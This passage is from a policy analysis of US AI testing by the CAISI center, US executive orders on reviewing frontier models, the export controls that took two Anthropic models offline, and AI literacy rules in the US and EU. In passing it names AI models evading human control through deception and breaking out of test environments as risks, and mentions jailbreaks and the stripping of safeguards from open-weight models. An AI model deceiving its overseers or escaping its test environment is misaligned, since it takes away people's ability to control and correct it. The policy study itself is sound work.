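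The center's later work also shows that it could report results unwelcome to a government in a race. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school examinations. Each model *i* gets an ability score θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty score δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

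p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

The center fits a statistical model to all the results and converts the estimated abilities to a more readable scale. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 has a better than 90 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had appeared only about two months behind. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some were private, so a developer could not have trained its model on those questions.

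Measuring who is ahead can also serve safety. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. The lag between leading American models and these models therefore gives a rough idea of how long a dangerous ability takes to spread from a few companies' servers to anyone with enough computing power. For hacking, the delay can be short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the cyber abilities of that open-weight model, released in June 2026, as level with those of an American model from February.

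### Risks kept, dropped and added

The table compares what six published evaluations report. The first dates from before the renaming.

| Subject | o1, Dec 2024 | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology with potential for misuse | Yes | No | No | No | Refusals only | No |
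| Improving other AI models | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Resistance to hijacking | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Cyber only |
| Chinese censorship or propaganda | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Price | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adoption | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Hacking is the only risk that appears in every column, and the center's methods for measuring it became more realistic. In July 2026 it again worked with the British institute, this time to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.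 K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

The center's published evaluations stopped covering biology, then covered it again in July 2026 in a different form. The center asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did. That comparison probably favours the American models, because the center tested them with the developers' extra filters switched on, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded files. But a person planning to misuse an open-weight model would run it in much the same way.

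The test in which a model has to improve other AI systems has not returned. The risk it addressed has since become more pressing, because AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to prepare for later advances. Watermarking, which Kelly had made central to the institute's work, is also missing from Lutnick's list. Congress may restore some of that work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill directing NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content.

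The table leaves out the center's unpublished work. The center's tests of American models depend on agreements with their developers. In an update on its work with the center after the renaming, OpenAI describes joint attempts to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, as well as security testing of its products. So the center kept working on biology even while its own reports didn't cover the subject.

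The new competitiveness tasks changed the center's work mostly by adding to it. The center began to cover price, adoption and propaganda, and largely continued its national security tests. None of the six evaluations, including the one from the Biden years, examined whether a model treats groups of people unfairly, so the renaming cannot explain that gap. User training did not replace testing either, since it is not among the center's tasks. The closest match to the claim about competitiveness and users is an initiative meant, according to NIST, to ensure that the next generation of AI "is widely adopted with confidence" and works securely on its users' behalf. The initiative relies on technical standards, on the reasoning that security helps adoption.

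### Ten million dollars

The center was given more tasks but not much more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. With a small budget, the center has to choose between subjects, because engineers who spend time on prices or download counts have less time for biology. This may explain some of the gaps in the table better than any policy does.

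Members of Congress from both parties have tried to establish the center by statute. Without one, a Commerce Secretary can rename it or change its tasks with a press release. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

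Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but asked members not to endanger the bill's progress. At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill on AI literacy in schools, with one Republican opposed. These legislators were funding both users' skills and model testing as ways to make AI safer, and they disagreed about how much more to give the testing center.

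The center also had a leadership problem that more money would not have solved. In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns became director and lost the job four days later. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that "many" believe the cause was the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. Because the center depends on voluntary cooperation, it needs a director whom companies can expect to deal with next year, and frequent turnover makes that harder.

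### Fewer reports and a new chain of command

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told the center in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much the public should see. Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials about the reported instruction in a letter of 26 June (Budd, 2026).

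The halt either did not take effect immediately or had exceptions. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July but quotes the developer's market value as of 17 July, so it must have appeared after its stated date. The assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, followed on 23 July. In August, Khanna complained that the center had stopped publishing on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. But the center's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro had already omitted that subject, so the June order cannot fully explain the change. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

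Officials could have good reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks might help an attacker, and a developer may share more if its weaknesses stay private. But publication matters more for this center than it would for a regulator, because the center sets no binding standards. The Associated Press contrasts it with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and also sets national standards. When the testing center cannot publish, a hospital or bank choosing between models learns nothing from its work. The center can still warn the developer and other officials, who may or may not act.

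The people who receive those warnings are changing too. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the two officials Budd had written to, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises that report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

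Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but the administration has an incentive to interfere. It has announced that American AI dominates, so a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses helps it and a similar report on an American model hurts it. The two assessments published in July fit that pattern, but they also have a more innocent explanation, because the center can test an open-weight model without negotiating with its developer over what to publish.

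Others reply that a small unit deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook, and that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, since the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, and officials who decide what to do about a dangerous model could hear of it sooner. More money is less certain, because Congress sets the budget, and some of the legislators who would have to raise it have spent the summer asking why they can no longer read the center's reports.

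## US executive orders on the most capable models

The US government's process for reviewing frontier models before release is based on Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Two earlier orders, from October 2023 and January 2025, also set its approach to the most capable models. All three orders promote American leadership in AI, but the government asked very different things of the companies that build the models under each one.

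### Three purposes and one reporting duty

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has a competitiveness clause. Biden wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and he made innovation and competition one of the order's eight principles. But he defined leadership to include "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly", so a safety test could count towards the American lead.

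Biden also used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Secretary require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general models that are good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be. Biden's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company had to report its training plans, its measures against theft of the model, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws.

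Until officials wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Because the model thresholds were based on computation, developers could work out before training whether a model would be covered, although computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

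The reporting duty was modest because a bad result gave officials no new power to stop a release and, until NIST published guidance on testing, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that goal. The new order imposed no duties on developers, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

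A developer duty had disappeared just as the competitiveness wording became much stronger. Although this timing fits the claim about such wording, the new wording cannot have been the cause, because the duty was already gone when Trump signed it. The repeal and the new wording more likely had the same origin. Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

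In Executive Order 14409, the White House credits the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns.

| | 14110 (October 2023) | 14179 (January 2025) | 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Govern AI "safely and responsibly", and lead | "global AI dominance" | "promote AI innovation and security" |
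| Models singled out | Those above a published amount of training computation | None | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| What developers must do | Report training plans, protections against theft and red-team results | Nothing | Nothing, but they may offer early access |
| Main dangers named | Weapons, hacking, loss of human control, fraud, discrimination | "ideological bias" | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology |

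### From a classified test to early access

Trump gave officials 60 days to build a process for frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which defends civilian government networks, had to jointly develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, which oversees the testing center, is only consulted.

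A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations the two choose together. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. The total delay can therefore exceed 30 days, although press reports often describe the 30 days as the time before release.

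Releasing a model in stages is meant to let defenders use it before attackers can. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the control software of several hundred water utilities. A utility with early access can find the flaw first, and with luck, the utilities will have installed a patch by the time a criminal can use the model. The order also creates a cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, which is meant to keep participants from duplicating searches, confirm that the flaws they find are real, and decide which patches should go out first.

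To the same end, Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking.

Participation in both the clearinghouse and the early-access scheme is voluntary, and the section on frontier models ends with the clause against mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, an essay from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets that clause as a rejection of "an FDA for AI". Under that idea, then popular in Washington, an agency would have approved models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The essay also argues that a workable mandatory system would need the benchmark, and that the benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing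 models than Biden's order was.

Testing what a model can do is the right choice of measure, because it will catch an efficient model that Biden's computation threshold would have missed. But Biden published his threshold, whereas officials share the new one with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A small company may not learn that its model has crossed the threshold unless it asks.

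### The signing that Trump called off

The order was a change of course for an administration that had mostly tried to minimise AI regulation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with executives from the leading companies expected at the event. He cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The order he signed twelve days later gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier version.

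The only other notable difference the lobbying firm BGR found was that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window.

This is unusually direct evidence that worry about competitiveness can affect a safety measure. The president cited the American lead as his reason for refusing to sign, and the text then moved toward what the industry wanted. But it doesn't show that the shorter window changed his mind. He may have cared more about something officials explained to him in private, or the companies may have won the 30 days by themselves. A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong forum post, had expected a much larger retreat after Trump's remarks in May, and saw the signed order as a defeat for the officials who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

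Trump's objection on competitiveness grounds shortened the review but left the classified benchmark and early access in place. It did not make a mandatory review voluntary, because the draft was already voluntary, according to descriptions that circulated in May. Nobody had proposed training users as a substitute for the review.

### Two models offline and one delayed

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department showed that it could get a model withdrawn without a licensing scheme. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, against two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to a limited group, but had released Fable 5, a less powerful version, widely that week.

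The department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. According to Fortune (2026), the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut both models down for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, called the ban the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models.

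The government did not publish the directive, so the reasons for it come from leaks and press reports. Reuters obtained the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic. Lutnick was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, reports that the decision was apparently the result of a report from Amazon about a jailbreak. It objects that the Commerce Department relied on no formal test or agreed threshold, and acted only after customers had started using the model.

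The legal basis was also doubtful. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that an AI model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department's export office has said "potential access" to controlled technology is not a release. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's outputs. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 while clearing away Biden's regulations, and so gave up what might have been the most straightforward legal route.

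Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). By then OpenAI had also restricted a model, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

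The June decisions did not follow the procedure in Executive Order 14409, because officials did not finish the early-access framework until August. They are therefore weak evidence of how the order works, but they do show what the administration was prepared to do while dominance was its stated policy. The forecasting firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. In his letter, Lutnick gave the same rivals as a reason to restrict. The aim of staying ahead of China gives officials little help in choosing between these positions, because it can justify releasing a model quickly, so that American companies win the market, or withholding it, so that China's military can't use it.

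### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House finished the early-access framework by its deadline at the start of August but has not published it. Explaining the decision, an official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group, including Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026).

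Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. They described a covered model as one that is closed (nobody outside the company can download it), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

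During a government review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several agencies would take part. They also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the test results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix serious problems that testers find.

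Critics have asked for the framework's text and sued to get it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatories ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit the nonprofit filed on 1 September, which seeks the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's view of its own legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

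Keeping the benchmarks secret is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Publishing how officials choose trusted partners, or how a company can dispute a decision, would reveal nothing about hacking. It would tell a small developer what to expect and let the public see whether officials treat competing companies alike.

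In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's AI policy, Open Magazine reported. The force adds another body to a process in which outsiders already struggled to tell who makes which decisions.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the website Lawfare in October, lists some things outsiders still don't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may share their models with foreign governments.

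In the article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who may have it early and when the public gets it, though no single step created a licensing system. He says companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export controls, and Conner doubts that it felt free to refuse. He also worries that, because the rules are secret, officials could in theory favour one political party by giving its national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the other party's.

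The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A company can decline to take part without breaking any rule. According to an article in Just Security, a website on law and security, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute authorizing them, and courts would have quickly blocked any attempt. The voluntary design also won some support from opponents of regulation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction", though he said this before the export controls.

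Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI had a finished product, waited, and released it widely after officials agreed. It is harder to apply to the framework, because nobody outside the process knows whether a company has refused to take part, or whether officials have asked for a delay and been turned down. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the lack of rules around it, and asks Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

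If Conner is right, a clause meant to protect innovation from licensing has not done so. It stopped officials from using the order to build a formal system, in which they would probably have had to publish criteria, give reasons for refusals and defend refusals in court. They could still make private requests, backed by powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. A developer might reasonably prefer a licence because it could read the conditions.

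### Hacking and the other risks

Trump's order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. A company might train a model with twice as much computation as Biden's threshold, and the model might be very good at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking. Biden's order would have required the company to report its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and any tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Under Trump's order, the model would fall below the NSA's threshold, and the company would not even be invited to share it early.

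The order also omits loss of human control, which Biden named in the definition of a dangerous model. The benchmark may catch part of this risk by accident, since a model needs some skill at hacking to break out of its test environment. But it measures whether a model can break into a system, which is little evidence of whether the model would do so without instructions. The order also does not address fraud, discrimination or harm to workers, all of which Biden discussed at length. States might have covered some of these risks, but Trump had already moved against state AI laws in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

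The gaps may be smaller in practice. If the framework refers to "national security risks" without defining them, officials could use it to ask about biological weapons. The testing center has also worked with OpenAI on that subject under a separate agreement.

Much of the focus on hacking comes from Mythos Preview, whose hacking risk had alarmed officials. Hacking is probably also the easiest danger to reconcile with the goal of dominance. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so giving it quickly to American banks and hospitals can count as both adoption and protection. Biological risks offer no such overlap, because a hospital cannot protect its patients against a new virus within 30 days.

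On this evidence, safety has moved towards national security and model testing. The order contains nothing about teaching the public to use AI well, and its only training-related measure expands government hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Excluding open models is hard to explain on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so officials have most reason to examine capable open models before release. The US government cannot expect the Chinese developers whose open models the testing center assessed in July to join a voluntary American scheme, but the framework would also exclude an American company that planned to publish an equally capable model.

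## AI literacy laws in the United States and the European Union

Laws on AI literacy are the most direct test of the claim that competitiveness clauses reduce safety to users' competence. If the claim is right, we would expect governments that want to lead in AI to protect these laws or add to them. In April 2025, Trump signed a separate order on teaching people to use AI. The United States has added literacy programmes, though with little new money. The European Union weakened its literacy duty, which applied to almost every organisation using AI at work, as part of a drive for competitiveness.

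### An education order about leadership

Executive Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), opens with a competitiveness clause. Trump wrote that for the United States to remain "a global leader in this technological revolution", young people need the skills to use and create AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the aim as maintaining "America's global dominance".

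The order makes it national policy to promote "AI literacy and proficiency", but it defines only "artificial intelligence" and leaves agencies to define "literacy". It never mentions safety, risk or harm. It comes closest in a few references to critical thinking and to students becoming "active and responsible participants in the workforce of the future".

Trump's order set up a task force, chaired by his science adviser, to run a national AI competition for students and teachers and to recruit companies, universities and nonprofits to produce online lessons. He also told the Education Secretary to prioritise AI in existing grants for teacher training. The first purpose he listed for those grants is "reducing time-intensive administrative tasks". A course on marking essays faster with a chatbot would fit that description. He did not ask for such a course to also show teachers how to notice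 when the chatbot marks unfairly.

The order directs agencies to their existing grants and to "industry commitments" rather than creating a fund, and all of it depends on the money Congress provides. The programmes that followed took a similar approach. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) lists a July 2025 letter from the Education Department on using federal grants for AI, a new AI priority for that department's grants, and its own August 2025 guidance encouraging states to spend workforce funds on AI skills. Many companies also signed a White House pledge to provide free AI education resources.

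This kept the cost to taxpayers low, but a state that spends its workforce money on AI courses has less for other training. AI companies also have a stronger commercial interest in lessons that lead people to use their products than in lessons about when not to use them.

### The Labor Department's curriculum

In February 2026 the Labor Department published a voluntary AI literacy framework for states, colleges, employers and workers. It defines AI literacy as the basic skills people need to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly" and focuses on generative AI.

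The U.S. Department of Labor divides AI literacy into five areas and gives five example topics for each. One area covers how AI works, including a warning that it can give confident but incorrect answers. Two are about productivity. Workers explore uses such as drafting documents and transcribing audio, and learn to direct AI with clear prompts and relevant data. The other two are about error and harm. Workers learn to check facts against trusted sources and spot faulty logic, and to keep confidential information out of AI tools and report misuse.

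By a rough count, ten of the 25 topics cover getting more out of AI, and about a dozen cover errors, misuse or human judgement. The department's framework therefore covers more than productivity, even though the department presents it as a contribution to the administration's "reindustrialization agenda". The department also tells workers to avoid overreliance on AI, a subject that OMB had dropped from its training requirement for federal operators the year before.

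The framework makes the worker the final check on an AI tool's errors. The department wrote that "Workers remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools", so a clerk who misses an invented figure in a report is responsible for it. This is sensible advice for a clerk, and a training guide could not impose duties on the company that built the tool. But a government that relied on this guide for safety would be asking the person who knows least about the tool to catch its mistakes.

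Because the framework focuses on generative AI, it is also less useful for systems that sort people, such as software that ranks job applicants. Training in how to use AI can help the recruiter who reads the ranking, but it wouldn't protect the applicant, who doesn't use the system.

### The literacy bills in Congress

The Literacy in Future Technologies Artificial Intelligence Act, or LIFT AI Act, would support AI literacy in schools. The House Science Committee approved it 34 to 1 in June 2026. Roll Call reported that the one opponent, Utah Republican Mike Kennedy, did not explain his vote at the meeting.

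The U.S. Congress bill defines AI literacy, which Trump's order did not. Under the bill, an AI-literate student has the age-appropriate knowledge and ability to "use artificial intelligence effectively", "critically interpret outputs", "solve problems in an AI-enabled world" and "mitigate potential risks". The definition is split evenly between doing more with AI and noticing when something is wrong.

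The U.S. Senate's *LIFT AI Act* (2026), introduced in April by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Mike Rounds, has the same definition. Its opening passage takes whole phrases from Trump's order and adds that "strategic adversaries" are pursuing AI for surveillance, weapons and economic competition, so "maintaining United States leadership through an AI literate public is essential". The bill's competitiveness wording is stronger than the order's, yet its definition includes risk, which the order omits altogether. If such wording pushed error and harm out of literacy teaching, the bill would be more likely than the order to leave out risk.

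The bill would have modest effects. It would allow the National Science Foundation to fund research on lessons, teacher training and ways to measure AI literacy, but the Senate version does not authorise a specific sum, and schools would not have to teach the results. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) lists Google and a technology trade association among the bill's supporters. Their support fits the idea that industry likes safety measures aimed at users, though few people have a reason to oppose a bill that pays for lessons and regulates nobody. The Office of Rep. Gabe Amo's *May the Force Be With You!* (2026) describes the goal as helping teachers and students become "informed, responsible AI users".

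On the same day, the committee voted 33 to 0 for a wider bill on AI scholarships, fellowships and teacher training. Members added workshops to find gaps in the evidence on how AI in the classroom affects children. They voted down a proposal for up to eight AI centres at community and technical colleges.

Another bill approved that day could make AI literacy more useful. It would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws and failures in AI systems. A nurse who notices that a chatbot has given the wrong dose can protect her own patient. If she can also report the error through such a programme, the developer may fix it for every hospital.

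In September, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office announced more legislation to help schools build AI labs and train teachers (*Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education*, 2026).

### Europe's duty on employers

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act made AI literacy an employer's responsibility. From 2 February 2025, it applied to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and to deployers. Both had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, as quoted in the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025).

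The literacy duty applied whatever the level of risk, to a bakery that wrote its adverts with a chatbot as well as to a bank that used AI to score loan applicants. How much literacy was sufficient depended on what staff already knew, how they would use the system and whom they would use it on. The bakery could probably have met the duty with a page of advice, while the bank would have needed to make sure that its loan officers understood what the scores meant and how they could be wrong.

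The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy leans towards safety and doesn't mention productivity. It covers the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way, and "awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause". The definition also includes people affected by AI, such as loan applicants, but Article 4 did not make anyone responsible for teaching them.

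Article 4 did not require a set number of training hours, an exam or a certificate. The duty took effect for companies 18 months before national authorities were due to start enforcing it in August 2026.

### How the duty changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), begins with the Commission's commitment to policies that strengthen the EU's "competitiveness and lighten the regulatory burdens". It calls Article 4 an "unspecified obligation" and proposes that the Commission and national governments instead encourage companies to train their staff.

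The Commission kept a separate duty on deployers of high-risk AI, who must give the people overseeing it the necessary competence and training. This limit is reasonable because it exempts businesses that don't use high-risk AI, such as a bakery, but still covers a bank that does. But the Commission also proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the final amendment delays them until at least December 2027. If legislators had accepted the Commission's version of Article 4 with that delay, the bank would have had neither the Article 4 literacy duty nor the high-risk training duty for more than a year.

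National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the European Union, disagreed about who should be responsible for AI literacy. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to move at least part of that responsibility to governments and the Commission, while Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted it to stay mainly with companies.

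The Commission had cited competitiveness as a reason to remove the AI literacy duty, and a February 2026 draft, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), kept the Commission's voluntary model. Estonia objected that companies should stay involved because the "development of AI literacy is necessary for competitiveness", and suggested that governments support them instead of taking over the task.

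The European Parliament supported keeping an AI literacy obligation on providers and deployers. Two of its committees voted to keep one on 18 March, five days after the Council settled its negotiating position (law.co.il, *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act*, 2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

But Parliament had already softened the wording. According to the summary on its page *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, companies would have to take steps "to help improve AI literacy among their staff", with no mention of a "sufficient level". In the same position, Parliament asked the AI Office to promote innovation and competitiveness alongside fundamental rights, so its members evidently saw no contradiction between competitiveness and a literacy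 duty.

The final text is close to Parliament's version and requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Parliament approved it in June 2026 and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union published the amendment on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, about a week before authorities were due to start enforcing the old version.

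| Version | Must companies act? | What must they aim for? | What must public bodies do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Article 4, applied from February 2025 | Yes | A sufficient level of literacy, as far as they can | Nothing under this article |
| Commission, November 2025 | No | A sufficient level, if they choose to act | Encourage companies |
| Council draft, February 2026 | No | A sufficient level, if they choose to act | Encourage companies, with common objectives |
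| Parliament, March 2026 | Yes | Better literacy among staff | Support companies and promote literacy in society |
| Final text, July 2026 | Yes | Support for literacy, with no specific level | Support companies, publish examples and recommend common objectives |

Legislators added that companies do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" for any one person. The old article did not require a guarantee either, only that companies do their best. Removing the word "sufficient" matters more. Under the old wording, if a loan officer did not understand the scores, an authority could have asked whether her bank had done enough to teach her. The bank can now answer that it held a webinar, even if she still does not understand them.

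The authority could still object if the webinar was about writing adverts, because the measures must take account of how staff will use the system and whom it will affect. But it would be much harder for the authority to object that the webinar was too short.

### The reasons in recital 8

EU legislators gave their reasons for the amendment in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law. In recital 8, they wrote that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every kind of provider and deployer and created an additional burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises". They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions".

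The burden on small companies is the best of these arguments. The owner of a firm with six employees had to work out without a lawyer what "sufficient" meant, and might have faced a penalty for getting it wrong. The Commission will now have to publish practical examples of compliance, which should help. But it could have published them under the old wording, and they would have removed much of the uncertainty without lowering the standard.

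The point about strategic priorities is weaker, because a company that would train its staff well anyway loses little from a legal duty to do so. The duty mattered for companies that would not have done so without it.

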